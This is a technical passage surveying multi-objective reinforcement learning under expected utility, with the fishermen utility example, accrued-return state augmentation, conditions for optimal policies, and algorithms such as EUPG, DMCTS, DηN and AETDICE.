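One more standard gamble fixed the scale. Hilborn compared a sure outcome, with the best income and the worst levels of the other two attributes, to a lottery that gave the best level of all three with probability p and the worst level of all three otherwise. Hilborn was indifferent at p = 0.8, so k₁ = 0.8, and it follows that k₂ = 0.36 and k₃ = 0.17.

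The three constants add up to 1.33, which is more than 1, so k is negative. Solving

1 + k = (1 + 0.8k)(1 + 0.36k)(1 + 0.17k)

gives k ≈ −0.73. Keeney then checked the sign with a question of the P-and-Q kind, about two lotteries with the same chances for income and for working days but different pairings. Hilborn's choice confirmed that the constants should add up to more than 1.

The constants depend on the ranges Keeney chose, so they do not measure how important each attribute is in general. Income has a constant of 0.8 because it can rise by $25,000. If the best possible income were $8,000, the full rise would be worth 0.4 on the same scale, only slightly more than the 0.36 for going from 100 working days to none.

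Keeney originally included a fourth attribute, the number of boats in the area, but it appeared to violate the independence conditions. Hilborn thought the fishermen would pay more to avoid crowding if they fished on many days than on few, so the trade-off between income and crowding would depend on the number of fishing days. Keeney and Hilborn dropped the attribute because crowding seemed unlikely to affect the evaluation of policies much. Keeney calls the results preliminary, and the fishermen still had to be asked about their preferences.

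### When the methods disagree

Standard gambles and time trade-off questions can produce different utilities for the same person, even if that person's preferences are perfectly consistent. Suppose a patient values t years in a certain state of health at h · √t, where h is 1 for full health, and considers ten years in poor health as good as eight years in full health. A common calculation assumes that utility rises in proportion to years, so it takes 8/10 = 0.8 as the utility of poor health. Under the patient's actual utility function, h · √10 = √8, so h is about 0.89. The standard gamble also gives 0.89, because the patient is indifferent between ten years in poor health and a gamble with a 0.89 probability of ten healthy years and immediate death otherwise. The two methods agree once the analyst accounts for how the patient's utility depends on years.

 

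Conventional measures of risk attitude confound how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another with how that person feels about taking risks. *Relative Risk Aversion* (1982) separates the two. Hilborn's $8,000 may arise because the first few thousand dollars matter most to a fisherman, because fishermen dislike uncertainty, or both. The combined effect is enough for an agent that maximises ESR. The distinction matters when an analyst chooses between gambles using ratings that people gave without any mention of chance.

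Other disagreements come from how people treat probabilities. In experiments, people tend to give small probabilities too much weight and medium or large ones too little. Someone who is indifferent between a sure $10 and a 60% chance of $20 seems risk averse, with u(10) = 0.6 on a scale where u(0) = 0 and u(20) = 1. But a person who values money in proportion to its amount and treats 60% as if it were 50% would give the same answer. Trade-off questions avoid this distortion because they contain no probabilities.

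Keeney's function relies on answers to both kinds of question, so an error in one probability can affect the whole result. With his income curve and trade-offs unchanged, the three constants add up to about 1.67k₁, which exceeds 1 only if k₁ is above 0.60. If Hilborn weighted the 80% chance as if it were 60%, k would be almost exactly 0, and the fishermen's objectives would be neither complements nor substitutes. The question about pairings is a better test of the sign of k, because all the outcomes in both lotteries are equally likely. Any distortion that depends only on probability therefore cancels out, although one that also depends on how good the outcome is would remain.

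## Why must the agent keep track of what it has already received?

A utility function scores a whole run, but the agent has to choose one action at a time. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the Bellman equation makes this possible:

V(s) = max E[r + γV(s′)],

where V(s) is the best expected return from state s, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions available in s. An algorithm can begin with the last decision of a run and work backwards, and it never has to reconsider a later decision when it comes to an earlier one.

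An agent that maximizes expected return can ignore what it has already received. Suppose there is no discounting and the agent has collected y before reaching state s. Its total will be y plus some future return X, so its expected total is y + E[X]. Since y is the same for every option, the option with the highest E[X] is best, no matter how large y is. With a nonlinear utility function u, the agent has to compare E[u(y + X)] instead, and the best option can depend on y.

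### One choice, two answers

Rodriguez-Soto gives an example with a single objective in his Theorem 11. The agent first receives 10 for certain. It then chooses between a gamble that pays 30 or 10 with equal chance and a sure 19, after which the run ends. The utility function is continuous and strictly increasing:

- u(x) = x up to 10
- u(x) = 19x − 180 from 10 to 20
- u(x) = 10x above 20

| | Gamble | Sure 19 |
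|---|---|---|
| From the start | ½ · u(40) + ½ · u(20) = 300 | u(29) = 290 |
| From the second state, ignoring the first 10 | ½ · u(30) + ½ · u(10) = 155 | u(19) = 181 |

An algorithm that works backwards and ignores the first 10 chooses the sure 19, which gives an expected utility of 290 instead of 300. It chooses wrongly because u is steepest between 10 and 20. Without the first 10, the gamble may give a total at the bottom of that range, while the sure 19 is near the top. Adding the first 10 brings every possible total to at least 20, where u is a straight line, so the gamble is better because its average is higher.

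Rodriguez-Soto concludes that no policy is optimal from both states. He calls policies that are optimal from the start but seem suboptimal later "contradictory", and he wants algorithms to check for optimality from every state. But the contradiction comes entirely from leaving out the 10. An agent that arrives from the first state already has it, so for that agent the gamble is still better, by 300 to 290. Only an agent that starts in the second state with nothing should take the sure 19. A policy that looks at the accrued return can get both cases right. (Preferences that violate the independence axiom can make an agent abandon its plan even if it counts everything it has received, which is a separate problem.)

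Past rewards can change which choice is best even when nothing is random. In Theorem 10, the utility is x₁² + x₂², and the agent receives (1, 0) before choosing between (0, 6) and (4, 4). If the agent ignores the reward it already has, (0, 6) looks better, with a utility of 36 against 32. When that reward is included, (4, 4) is better, with 41 against 37, because the earlier reward adds 9 to the utility of (4, 4) by raising the first total from 4 to 5, but adds only 1 to the utility of (0, 6) by raising it from 0 to 1.

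### Adding the accrued return to the state

The remedy is to treat "in the second state with 10" and "in the second state with nothing" as different situations. The agent then bases its decisions on an augmented state (s, y), where s is the state of the environment and y is the accrued return, a vector if there are several objectives. Whenever the environment pays r, the designer gives the agent the scalar reward

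u(y + r) − u(y),

which is the amount by which r raises the utility of what the agent has so far. Over a run with three rewards, these amounts add up to

[u(r₀) − u(0)] + [u(r₀ + r₁) − u(r₀)] + [u(r₀ + r₁ + r₂) − u(r₀ + r₁)] = u(r₀ + r₁ + r₂) − u(0).

All the intermediate terms cancel (a telescoping sum), so the expected total is E[u(G)] − u(0). Because u(0) is the same for every policy, maximising expected utility in the original process is the same as maximising ordinary expected reward in a larger process whose states are the augmented states. The Bellman equation holds in this larger process because the probabilities of the next reward and the next augmented state depend only on the current augmented state and the action. Ávila Pires and colleagues also show how redesigning the reward can turn problems about return distributions into ordinary reinforcement learning.

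In the example, the first step adds u(10) − u(0) = 10 in utility. In the second state, with 10 already received, the gamble adds 290 on average and the sure 19 adds 280, which gives the correct totals of 300 and 290.

The painkiller example from earlier works in the same way with two objectives. It has only one state but three possible accrued returns after the first month. The table gives the expected product of total relief and total comfort for each drug in the second month.

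| Accrued return | Mild next | Strong next |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2): strong, tolerated | 16 | 18 |
| (3, 0): strong, side effects | 8 | 6 |
| (1, 2): mild | 8 | 12 |

Working backwards, we find that starting with the strong drug is worth ½ · 18 + ½ · 8 = 13, and starting with the mild one is worth 12. The result is the policy *careful*, which repeats the strong drug only if the patient tolerated it.

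An agent that tracks its past rewards can still choose badly if it averages future reward vectors before scoring them. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues show this in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with the utility function u = 2x₁ − x₂x₃. One action gives (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal chance, and either result is worth 9. The other always gives (8, −3, −3), which is worth 7. An agent that stores the average vector for each action records (7, −3, −3) for the first, scores it at 5 and chooses the worse action. Its accrued return is zero in both cases, so adding that return to the state changes nothing. The same error can also occur in a deterministic environment if an agent chooses randomly between two later actions with equal utility but different vectors. The telescoping reward avoids the error because it applies u before averaging.

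### Discounting adds a clock

With discounting, a reward r at step t adds γᵗr to the return, so the scalar reward becomes

u(y + γᵗr) − u(y),

where y is the discounted sum so far. The designer has to add up these scalar rewards without discounting them again, because otherwise the terms no longer cancel.

The agent now has to know t as well as y. Vamplew and colleagues point out that an agent may reach the same state with the same accrued return after different numbers of steps, and its best action may then differ. They suggest including γᵗ in the augmented state rather than t, because γᵗ stays between 0 and 1. They believe nobody working on multi-objective Q-learning, which learns a value for each action in each state, had noticed this requirement. According to Ávila Pires and colleagues, however, Bäuerle and Rieder had already tracked both the accrued return and γᵗ in 2014, in research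 on risk with a single objective.

For example, suppose γ = ½, utility equals the return up to a maximum of 10, and the agent has accrued 8. Its last choice is between a sure reward of 6 and an even chance of 0 or 16.

| Steps so far | Weight of the next reward | Sure 6 | 0 or 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | ⅛ | 8.75 | 9 |

After one step, the sure reward is enough to reach the maximum. After three steps it no longer is, so the agent should gamble.

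Ávila Pires and colleagues combine the accrued return and the clock into one number per objective, which they call the stock. After each reward r, the stock changes from c to (c + r)/γ, which keeps it in units of current rewards. Suppose the agent in the example starts with a stock of −10, because it is 10 short of the maximum. After a reward of 8, its stock is (−10 + 8)/½ = −4. If it then receives nothing for two steps, its stock falls to −16. The best choice changes because a reward of 6 covers a shortfall of 4 but not one of 16.

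This method works only if multiplying all outcomes by γ never changes how the agent ranks lotteries over them. For expected utility, Ávila Pires and colleagues show that this requires

u(γx) = αu(x) + (1 − α)u(0)

for some fixed α. Penalties for the distance from a target satisfy this condition if the initial stock encodes the target. The probability of beating a target by a fixed margin does not.

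If a run never ends, the accrued return only approaches G, and the scalar rewards add up to u(G) − u(0) only if u is continuous at G. For example, suppose that γ = ½ and the original reward is 1 at every step. The return is then 2, but the accrued return is always below 2. If u is 1 for returns of at least 2 and 0 otherwise, the run has utility 1, yet every scalar reward is 0.

### The size of the larger process

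Adding the accrued return to the state can make the decision process much larger. With two objectives, 30 steps, whole-number rewards from 0 to 10 and no discounting, each total can be any whole number from 0 to 300, so there are up to 301 × 301 = 90,601 accrued vectors for every state of the environment. With a third objective, there are up to 27 million.

Discounting can increase the number of possible totals the agent must track, because the order of the rewards then matters. If a single objective gives a reward of 0 or 1 at each of 30 steps, there are 31 possible totals without discounting. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, each of the 2³⁰ possible sequences, about a billion, gives a different total.

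Often the agent doesn't need the whole vector. If utility is the smaller of two totals, then

min(y₁ + x₁, y₂ + x₂) = y₁ + min(x₁, x₂ + (y₂ − y₁)).

The y₁ in front is the same for all options, so only the difference y₂ − y₁ affects the choice. In the example with 30 steps, that difference has 601 possible values, while the pair (y₁, y₂) has 90,601. Similarly, if u depends only on a weighted sum of the totals, the agent can track only that sum.

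With an exponential utility function such as u(x) = −e⁻ˣ, the agent doesn't need to keep track of the return it has already received. Since u(y + x) = e⁻ʸ · u(x), a past return of y multiplies the expected utility of every option by the same positive number, which leaves their order unchanged. With discounting, the agent still needs to keep track of the time step. Ávila Pires and colleagues cite a result by Marthe and colleagues that, for a single objective, a finite number of steps and no discounting, exponential and linear functions are the only utility functions for which working backwards from the last step succeeds without extra memory.

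Some environments also make memory unnecessary. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, mention deterministic environments and those that give rewards only at the last step, because the accrued return is then the same whenever the agent reaches a given state. This is not always true of deterministic environments, since an agent may return to a state or reach it by different routes, with different accrued returns. Suppose a single state offers a reward of (1, 0) or (0, 1) at each of two steps, and utility is the product of the two totals. Taking one of each gives a utility of 1, but no stationary policy averages more than ½.

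### Rewards after training

Vamplew and Foale also point out a practical drawback of augmenting the state. The agent still needs rewards after it has finished learning, because it must update its accrued return. An ordinary agent does not, because its policy depends only on the state. In a video game, the rewards remain available without extra equipment. But researchers have used thermal cameras, motion capture and accelerometers to measure rewards when training robots to fold clothes, open doors and handle fluids. A robot with an augmented state would need this equipment for as long as it operates.

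Vamplew and Foale suggest replacing the missing rewards with the predictions of a reward model, which is trained to predict the average reward of each transition. Their example shows that using the model can change which policy is best. Utility in the example is the smaller of two reward totals. One route gives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal chance, then lets the agent choose between the same two vectors. The other gives (3, 3) for certain. An agent that observes its rewards should take the first route, because it can then choose the vector that balances its totals and always score 4. An agent that relies on the reward model knows only that the first reward averages (2, 2), so on that route it would choose wrongly half the time and score 2 on average. It should take the second route, which always scores 3.

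Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend that, if rewards will be unavailable later, the agent should train with the reward model instead of the true rewards. That advice can go wrong if taken literally. Suppose the last choice of a run is between a sure (1, 1) and an even chance of (4, 0) or (0, 4), and the agent has accrued nothing so far. The model predicts (2, 2) for the gamble, which would be worth 2, but both actual outcomes are worth 0. The predictions should replace the rewards only in the augmented state, and the designer should still score each training run by its true rewards. Vamplew and Foale point to existing methods that could be adapted for this, which train an agent with information it will later lack.

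### Can a policy without memory be optimal?

Memory requires extra computation, so it would be convenient if some stationary policy always did just as well. In part of Theorem 8, Rodriguez-Soto claims that under ESR, if u is continuous, then for each state of a finite MOMDP some stationary policy does at least as well from that state as any other policy, including those with memory. The claim relies on an assumption that he conjectures but does not prove, that every return that any policy can produce is also a possible return of some stationary policy.

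A small example shows that the claim is false. The environment first pays (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal chance and moves to the same state in both cases. The agent then chooses (1, 0) or (0, 1) itself, and the run ends. Utility is the product of the two totals, which is continuous. A policy with memory picks whichever reward is missing, so it always ends with (1, 1) and scores 1. A stationary policy picks (1, 0) with some probability p, regardless of the first reward. It ends with (1, 1) with probability p if the first reward was (0, 1) and with probability 1 − p if it was (1, 0). Its expected utility is therefore

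½p + ½(1 − p) = ½,

whatever p is. (Discounting, which the theorem requires, multiplies both scores by γ.) Vamplew and Foale give an example with the same structure, in which the utility is the smaller total and the scores are 4 with memory and 2 without.

Rodriguez-Soto's assumption holds here, because a stationary policy that chooses by coin toss can produce all three possible returns, (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). But the assumption concerns only which returns are possible, while expected utility also depends on how likely each one is. His proof ends by taking the maximum over stationary policies alone, so it could show at most that a policy is the best of the stationary ones.

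The theorem fails even though its assumption is true for every finite process with discounting. The assumption is true because a policy that picks all actions with equal probability has some chance of producing any finite sequence of events that another policy can produce, and whatever follows a long enough sequence barely changes the return. Rodriguez-Soto expects that algorithms for ESR will have to look for non-stationary policies, which fits the example better than his theorem.

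Under SER with discounting, stationary policies are enough. For any given starting state, every policy has a stationary counterpart with the same average return, and SER depends only on that average. In the example without discounting, the policy with memory and a stationary policy that tosses a coin both average (1, 1), so both have an SER of 1. But if the agent may not randomise, memory helps under SER too, because always picking the same reward averages (1.5, 0.5) or (0.5, 1.5), which gives an SER of only 0.75.

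### Utility functions with no best policy

For some utility functions, no policy is optimal, with or without memory. Under ESR, this cannot happen if runs have a limited length and there are finitely many states, actions and possible rewards. In that case there are finitely many deterministic policies, even counting those with memory, so at least one of them has the highest score, and no randomised policy scores higher.

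Rodriguez-Soto's example for ESR, in Theorem 9, uses a run that never ends. A single state offers a reward of (1, 0) or (0, 1000) at every step, and the discount factor is γ = 0.1. If the discounted totals x₁ and x₂ are both positive, the utility is x₁ + x₂. Otherwise it is −1/(x₁ + x₂), which is negative. The agent therefore needs some reward on both objectives, but any positive amount is enough, so it should take (1, 0) at one step and (0, 1000) at all the others.

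| Step at which it takes (1, 0) | Return | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| first | (1, 111.1) | 112.1 |
| second | (0.1, 1011.1) | 1011.2 |
| third | (0.01, 1101.1) | 1101.1 |
| never | (0, 1111.1) | −0.0009 |

Waiting one more step always raises the utility, but waiting forever makes it negative. The utility approaches 1111.1, but no policy reaches it. Rodriguez-Soto rejects all stationary policies here, claiming that their utility is negative, but this is true only of deterministic ones. A policy that takes (1, 0) with a probability of 1% at every step eventually takes both actions, and its expected utility is about 1,100. His conclusion still holds, because lowering the probability always raises the expected utility unless the probability becomes zero, which makes the utility negative.

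Under SER, there can be no optimal policy even for a single decision, because randomised policies have infinitely many different average returns. In Theorem 3, the agent chooses (1, 0) with probability p and otherwise (0, 1), so its average return is (p, 1 − p). The utility is x₁/2 + x₂, plus a bonus of 1 if x₁ is positive. SER is therefore 2 − p/2 for any positive p, but only 1 if p = 0. No policy is optimal, because any positive p can be improved on by a smaller one. Under ESR, the same utility function gives (1, 0) a score of 1.5 and (0, 1) a score of 1, so always choosing (1, 0) is optimal.

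Both utility functions jump when an objective goes from zero to any positive amount, so neither is continuous. If u is continuous, Rodriguez-Soto's Theorem 5 guarantees that an optimal policy exists under SER from any given state of a finite discounted MOMDP. This is because the possible average returns form a closed and bounded set, and a continuous function always reaches a maximum on such a set.

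Continuity also guarantees that an optimal policy exists under ESR, although that policy may need memory. Take an infinite sequence of deterministic policies whose scores approach the highest possible limit. If there are finitely many states, actions and possible rewards, there are only finitely many ways to behave in the first n steps, so infinitely many of these policies behave identically in those steps. Narrowing the sequence to such policies for n = 1, then 2, then 3 and so on defines a complete policy. Its score equals the limit because, with discounting and a continuous u, what happens after many steps hardly changes the utility.

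Ávila Pires and colleagues allow infinitely many states and objectives other than expected utility. They say it is an open question whether an optimum exists in that setting with discounting. Their analysis doesn't require one, because they limit how steep u can be. If u also meets their condition on multiplying outcomes by γ, working backwards for n rounds gives a policy that falls short of the best possible score by at most a constant times γⁿ.

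A designer can often avoid the problem by specifying how much of an objective is enough. In the example for SER, the bonus could rise steadily from 0 at x₁ = 0 to 1 at x₁ = 0.1, and stay there. The best policy then chooses (1, 0) with probability 10%, for a score of 1.95.

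## How do algorithms maximise expected utility, and how well?

If a problem is small and its probabilities are known, working backwards over the augmented states gives the best policy exactly, as it did for the painkiller patient. Most problems have too many augmented states for this, or unknown probabilities, so the agent has to learn from its own runs, a simulator or recorded data.

| Method | Learns from | Stores | Applies u to |
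|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient (2018) | its own complete runs | a policy | the return of each run |
| Tree search (2022) | simulated runs | the average utility of each action tried | the return of each simulated run |
| Distributional dynamic programming (2025) | a model, or single steps | a distribution of future returns | accrued plus possible future returns |
| Offline optimisation (2026) | a fixed dataset | a policy and a value function | the accrued return before and after each step |

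### Policy gradient on the utility of a run

Roijers and colleagues named their method Expected Utility Policy Gradient (EUPG). A policy-gradient method adjusts the parameters θ of a function, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action. After a run, it makes the chosen actions more likely in proportion to how well the run went. The ordinary version measures this by the rewards that came after each action. EUPG uses the utility of the whole run instead, and the policy takes the accrued return y and the time t as inputs. One update has four steps:

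1. Follow the current policy to the end of a run, recording each state, accrued return and action.
2. Add up the reward vectors and compute u(G).
3. For every step of the run, add η · u(G) · ∇ log π(a | s, y, t) to θ, where η is a small learning rate and π is the probability of the action taken.
4. Discard the run and repeat with the new policy.

The formula holds only for runs of the current policy, so the agent can't reuse old ones, although it can average several fresh runs into one update. (Roijers and colleagues write the method as minimising a loss, −Σ u(G) log π. Their printed update adds the gradient of this loss to θ. It should subtract it, because adding it would make good actions rarer.)

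The painkiller example is small enough to do an update by hand. Let the probability of choosing the strong drug be p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), with a separate θ for the first month and for each accrued return that is possible after it. Every θ starts at 0, so the patient begins by choosing at random. Suppose the first run is the strong drug with side effects, then the mild drug. The return is (4, 2) and its utility is 8. For this policy, the gradient of log π is 1 − p when the patient takes the strong drug and −p when they take the mild one. With η = 0.1, the two parameters used in the run become

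θ(first month) = 0 + 0.1 · 8 · ½ = 0.4

θ(after side effects) = 0 + 0.1 · 8 · (−½) = −0.4.

The probability of starting with the strong drug rises from 0.5 to 0.60, and so does the probability of switching to the mild drug after side effects.

Both changes bring the policy closer to *careful*, the best one, but that was partly luck. If the patient had repeated the strong drug and tolerated it, the utility would have been 12, and θ(after side effects) would have risen by 0.6. No run in this example has a negative utility, so an update never makes a chosen action less likely. Better actions come out ahead only because their average increase is larger. After side effects, the mild drug leads to a utility of 8 and the strong drug to an average of 6. The random policy reaches this situation in a quarter of its runs, so the average change per run is

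0.1 · ¼ · [½ · 8 · (−½) + ½ · 6 · ½] = −0.0125.

The single run above moved the same parameter 32 times as far. This noise is why policy-gradient methods need so many runs.

If the update scored only future rewards, the patient would wrongly learn to choose the strong drug after side effects. The mild drug adds (1, 2), which scores 2, and the strong drug adds (3, 2) or (3, 0), which scores 3 on average.

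Roijers and colleagues tested this by comparing EUPG with three reduced versions, which left the accrued return out of the utility, out of the policy's inputs, or out of both. They averaged 16 runs of each. In one test, the problem of the cook who needs fish and wood, giving the policy the accrued return as an input mattered most. With five steps left at the river, a cook with two fish should leave for the woods, for an expected utility of about 1.65, but a cook with no fish should keep fishing, because leaving is worth nothing. The version that had this input but scored only future rewards learned a little faster than EUPG at first, then levelled off, and EUPG slowly overtook it.

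The other test was a randomly generated problem with 100 states, eight actions and four objectives, where u = v₁ + v₂² + v₃² + 0.1v₄. In a reversal of the first test's results, scoring the whole return was essential, while the extra input made little difference to the final score and slowed learning. Together, the tests support both parts of the method, but they don't show how EUPG compares with other kinds of algorithm, because every competitor was a reduced version of it.

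### What a critic should predict

The usual remedy for noisy updates is a critic, a second learned function that predicts how well a run will go. The agent then reinforces an action only to the extent that the result exceeds the prediction. Actor-critic methods combine a policy with a critic. In the painkiller example, the average utility after side effects is 7 under the random policy. Subtracting that average from the run's utility of 8 leaves 1, so θ(after side effects) changes by −0.05 instead of −0.4. The average change over many runs is still −0.0125.

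For this to work under ESR, the critic has to predict expected utility from the augmented state. If it instead predicts the average future reward vector, adds the accrued return and applies u to the sum, it repeats the earlier mistake of averaging before scoring, even if its prediction is accurate. For example, if utility is the smaller of the two objectives' totals, this critic values an even chance of (10, 0) or (0, 10) at 5, although the utility is 0 in every run.

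For a smooth u and a single objective, the size of the error follows from a standard approximation:

E[u(G)] ≈ u(E[G]) + ½ · u″(E[G]) · Var(G).

If u is concave, u″ is negative and the critic overestimates expected utility, especially for actions with highly variable results, so it pushes a risk-averse agent towards risk. If u is convex, the critic underestimates expected utility. With u(x) = x², for example, an even chance of 0 or 10 has an expected utility of 50, but the critic scores it at 25. More data cannot fix this error, whereas the bias from estimating SER with only a few runs shrinks as the number of runs grows.

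An ordinary critic on the augmented state avoids the error if it uses the scalar reward u(y + r) − u(y) introduced earlier. Alternatively, the critic can predict the whole distribution of future returns, and the agent can apply u to each possible result before averaging.

### Tree search with a simulator

An agent with a simulator can plan from its current situation instead of learning a policy for every situation in advance. Monte Carlo tree search does this by simulating many runs before each real action and recording the results in a tree of possible futures. Hayes and colleagues adapted it to ESR by applying u once, at the end of each simulated run. Their first version, NLU-MCTS (for "nonlinear utility"), repeats four steps:

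1. Selection: starting from the current situation, move down the tree. At each decision, take the action with the highest v/n + C√(ln N / n), where v is the total utility of the simulated runs that used the action, n is their number, and N is the number of runs that reached the decision. The simulator draws what happens next.
2. Expansion: on reaching a decision with an untried action, add that action to the tree and draw its result.
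3. Simulation: choose actions at random until the run ends.
4. Backpropagation: add the accrued return to the simulated rewards, compute the utility of the total, and use it to update v and n for every action on the path.

After a set number of rounds, the agent takes the real action with the highest average utility v/n. It observes the result and starts planning again.

In the selection formula, v/n favours actions that have done well, and the term with C favours actions the agent has rarely tried. Early estimates can be poor because the rest of each run is random. In the painkiller example, starting with the strong drug and then choosing at random is worth 12, and starting with the mild drug is worth 10. As the tree grows and the agent makes better choices in the second month, these estimates approach the correct values of 13 and 12.

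The balance between the two terms depends on the units of u. Multiplying u by 1,000 leaves every preference unchanged, but it makes v/n a thousand times larger and the term with C almost irrelevant. The agent may then stop exploring too early.

To explore, the second version, DMCTS, keeps J separate estimates of expected utility for each action. After each simulated run, it tosses a coin for every estimate to decide whether to include the new result. The estimates therefore disagree, especially after few runs. During planning, the algorithm draws one estimate at random for each action and takes the action whose drawn estimate is highest. The units of u now matter only through the starting values. The D stands for "distributional", which here refers to uncertainty about an average utility rather than the spread of returns.

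Hayes and colleagues tested DMCTS on a random problem with 20 states, varying the number of estimates per action, J. It did badly with one or two estimates, much better with 10, and better still with 100. Raising J to 500 or 1,000 brought no further gain, and running time rises in proportion to J.

Hayes and colleagues then compared DMCTS and NLU-MCTS with EUPG and with C51, an algorithm that learns the distribution of a single-objective return, averaging 10 runs of each. In their version of the fish-and-wood problem, the agent has 13 steps, catches a fish with probability 0.25 and finds wood with probability 0.65. DMCTS scored highest, followed by NLU-MCTS, EUPG and C51. For C51, they applied the utility function u to each reward separately. A single fish or piece of wood has utility 0, so C51 had no signal to learn from, and its poor result is not evidence against learning distributions.

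The methods had a lot of training for such a small problem. Before every real step, each method could practise on two complete runs from that point, or 260,000 practice runs over 10,000 episodes. Yet the cook has to decide at no more than 910 combinations of place, time, fish and wood. Working backwards over these combinations would give the exact optimum, and comparing the scores with it would show how much they could still improve. The search tree is much larger, with up to 3¹³ (about 1.6 million) complete histories, because it treats "fish, then nothing" and "nothing, then fish" as different.

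The harder test was a power system that must meet a city's demand for 24 hours. The agent controls one generator, and from hour 16 a storm makes a wind turbine's output uncertain. Utility is a product of the scores for cost, emissions and violations of operating limits.

| Method | Average utility (× 10²¹) |
|---|---|
| DMCTS | −1.54 |
| EUPG | −1.75 |
| NLU-MCTS | −1.80 |

According to the abstract, both tree-search methods outperform the previous best, but here NLU-MCTS finished slightly behind EUPG. The scale of the utilities may be the reason. Hayes and colleagues set C to √2, and if they did not rescale the utilities, a bonus of a few units would be too small to influence a choice between utilities this large.

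Both tree-search methods learned faster than EUPG, but part of the difference comes from having a simulator. They could query a model of the environment at any point and kept their trees from one episode to the next, whereas EUPG learns without a model. Hayes and colleagues also ran DMCTS with four other utility functions on the fish-and-wood problem and concluded that it learns a good policy for each. However, they rescaled the scores so that 1 is the highest utility DMCTS itself reached. The curves therefore show that it improved and stabilised, but not how close it came to the best possible policy.

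### Working backwards with whole distributions

The distributional dynamic programming of Ávila Pires and colleagues stores the distribution of future returns for each augmented state, which here contains the stock instead of the accrued return. In distributional value iteration, each round updates every augmented state as follows:

1. For each action, combine every possible reward with the stored distribution for the augmented state that follows.
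2. Add the stock to each possible future return, apply u and take the average.
3. Store the distribution that belongs to the action with the highest average.

In the painkiller example, the first round stores (3, 2) or (3, 0) with equal probability for a patient who tolerated the strong drug, and (1, 2) with certainty for one who had side effects. The second round combines these with the first month's rewards. Starting with the strong drug then gives (6, 4) and (6, 2) with probability ¼ each and (4, 2) with probability ½, which is the return distribution of *careful*.

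For expected utility, a table of averages would give the same policy as a table of distributions and take less space. Storing distributions allows optimising some criteria that are not expected utilities, at least when runs have limited length and there is no discounting. One example is a criterion that scores a policy 1 if its return is certain not to be negative and 0 otherwise.

When runs can go on forever, the result is only approximate, and the earlier γⁿ bound on the shortfall can shrink slowly. With γ = 0.997, the discount factor Ávila Pires and colleagues used in one experiment, the bound takes about 1,500 rounds to fall to 1% of its initial size.

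They also show how the method can fail if u has a jump. Suppose that at each step the agent can end the run and receive a reward of 1, or wait and receive 0, and that any positive return has utility 1. If the stored distribution is based on the agent ending the run at the next step, waiting now has the same estimated utility as ending it now, because discounting shrinks the reward but keeps it positive. The same calculation applies at every step, so the agent can wait forever and get a utility of 0.

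For problems too large for a table, Ávila Pires and colleagues developed an agent called DηN. It is based on QR-DQN, a deep-learning agent that predicts quantiles of the return for each action. DηN adds the stock as an input to the network and chooses the action with the highest average of u(stock + predicted return). After each step, it adjusts its prediction towards the reward it received plus the discounted prediction for the best next action.

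In the first experiment, the agent moves around a 4 × 4 grid where one corner gives a reward of 2 and another gives −1. The utility is minus the distance between the return and a target, and the designer sets the target through the starting stock. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained 30 agents and ran each for 200 episodes per target. The agents came close to the target returns on average. Training in the grid problems worked only when the starting stock varied at random, so that the agent practised with many targets. In the video game Pong, a single trained agent could reach various target scores.

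These improve on the 2018 method more than a higher score would, because one agent works for many utility functions of the same shape. But both tests control a single number. With several objectives, the network would need to represent their joint distribution, because separate quantiles for each objective could not distinguish the earlier policies P and Q.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline learning, an agent learns entirely from recorded runs. For ESR, *AETDICE* changes the recorded data so that an existing offline algorithm for scalar rewards can be used. The designer adds the accrued return y and the time to every state, and replaces each reward vector r with u(y + r) − u(y). The paper's ESR-IQL then applies implicit Q-learning to this data. A method published in 2025 by Peng, Tian and Fain also used the accrued return, but gave the agent the whole utility as a reward at the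 end of the run. Spreading the utility over the steps gives the agent earlier feedback.

The paper's main algorithm, also called AETDICE, covers a wider class of criteria:

h(E[f₁(G)], …, E[fₙ(G)]).

The functions f score each run, and h combines the average scores. The criterion is ESR if h is a weighted sum, and SER if the functions f return the totals for each objective.

When h is nonlinear, an agent cannot rely on choosing the best action in each state separately. Suppose the agent reaches a state on the left or one on the right with equal probability. On the left it can take (10, 0) or (4, 4), and on the right (0, 10) or (4, 4). Let SER be the smaller of the two objectives' average rewards. An agent that compares vectors within each state chooses (4, 4) in both, because the smaller reward is 4 rather than 0, and gets an SER of 4. Taking (10, 0) on the left and (0, 10) on the right averages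 (5, 5), for an SER of 5. The value of a choice on the left depends on what the policy does on the right. An agent that learns values state by state ignores this dependence, so better estimates of the reward vectors would not help it.

AETDICE therefore optimises how often the policy visits each augmented state and takes each action there, with a penalty for moving too far from the frequencies in the data. It works in three steps:

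1. Learn a value function ν for the augmented states and, if h is nonlinear, a weight for each of the averages.
2. For every recorded action, compute e, which is the weighted scalar reward plus the value of the next augmented state minus the value of the current one.
3. Train the policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving each one the weight max(0, e/β + 1), where β sets the strength of the penalty.

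An action with e = 0 keeps its ordinary weight, one with e = β gets twice that weight, and one with e = −β or less gets zero weight. The algorithm also keeps the averages as separate variables during training, so it never applies h to a small-sample average. This avoids the bias in simple estimates of SER.

In one test, a taxi has 50 steps to serve two groups of passengers who live far apart. The utility is the sum of the logarithms of the two groups' totals. The taxi served both groups in each episode when trained under ESR, but when trained under SER it usually served only one group per episode and balanced the groups across episodes. If the taxi had served the first group three times by the halfway point, the ESR policy switched to the second group and the SER policy continued with the first. On the ESR criterion, the ESR policy scored 1.197 and the SER policy scored 0.110, averaged over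 three independent training runs.

The next table gives ESR scores for maze navigation tasks and simulated walking robots. In the maze, utility is again a sum of logarithms. For the robots, it is the average of e^(x₁/50) and e^(x₂/50), which strongly rewards a high total on one objective. The last column gives the score of the best agent trained on a weighted sum.

| Test | AETDICE, trained for ESR | ESR-IQL | Weighted sum |
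|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, two goals | 6.67 | 6.56 | 3.67 |
| Maze, three goals | 6.79 | 7.20 | −0.26 |
| Ant robot, expert data | 1,067 | 1,251 | 1,221 |
| Ant robot, amateur data | – | 976 | 875 |
| Walker robot, amateur data | – | 6,711 | 8,120 |

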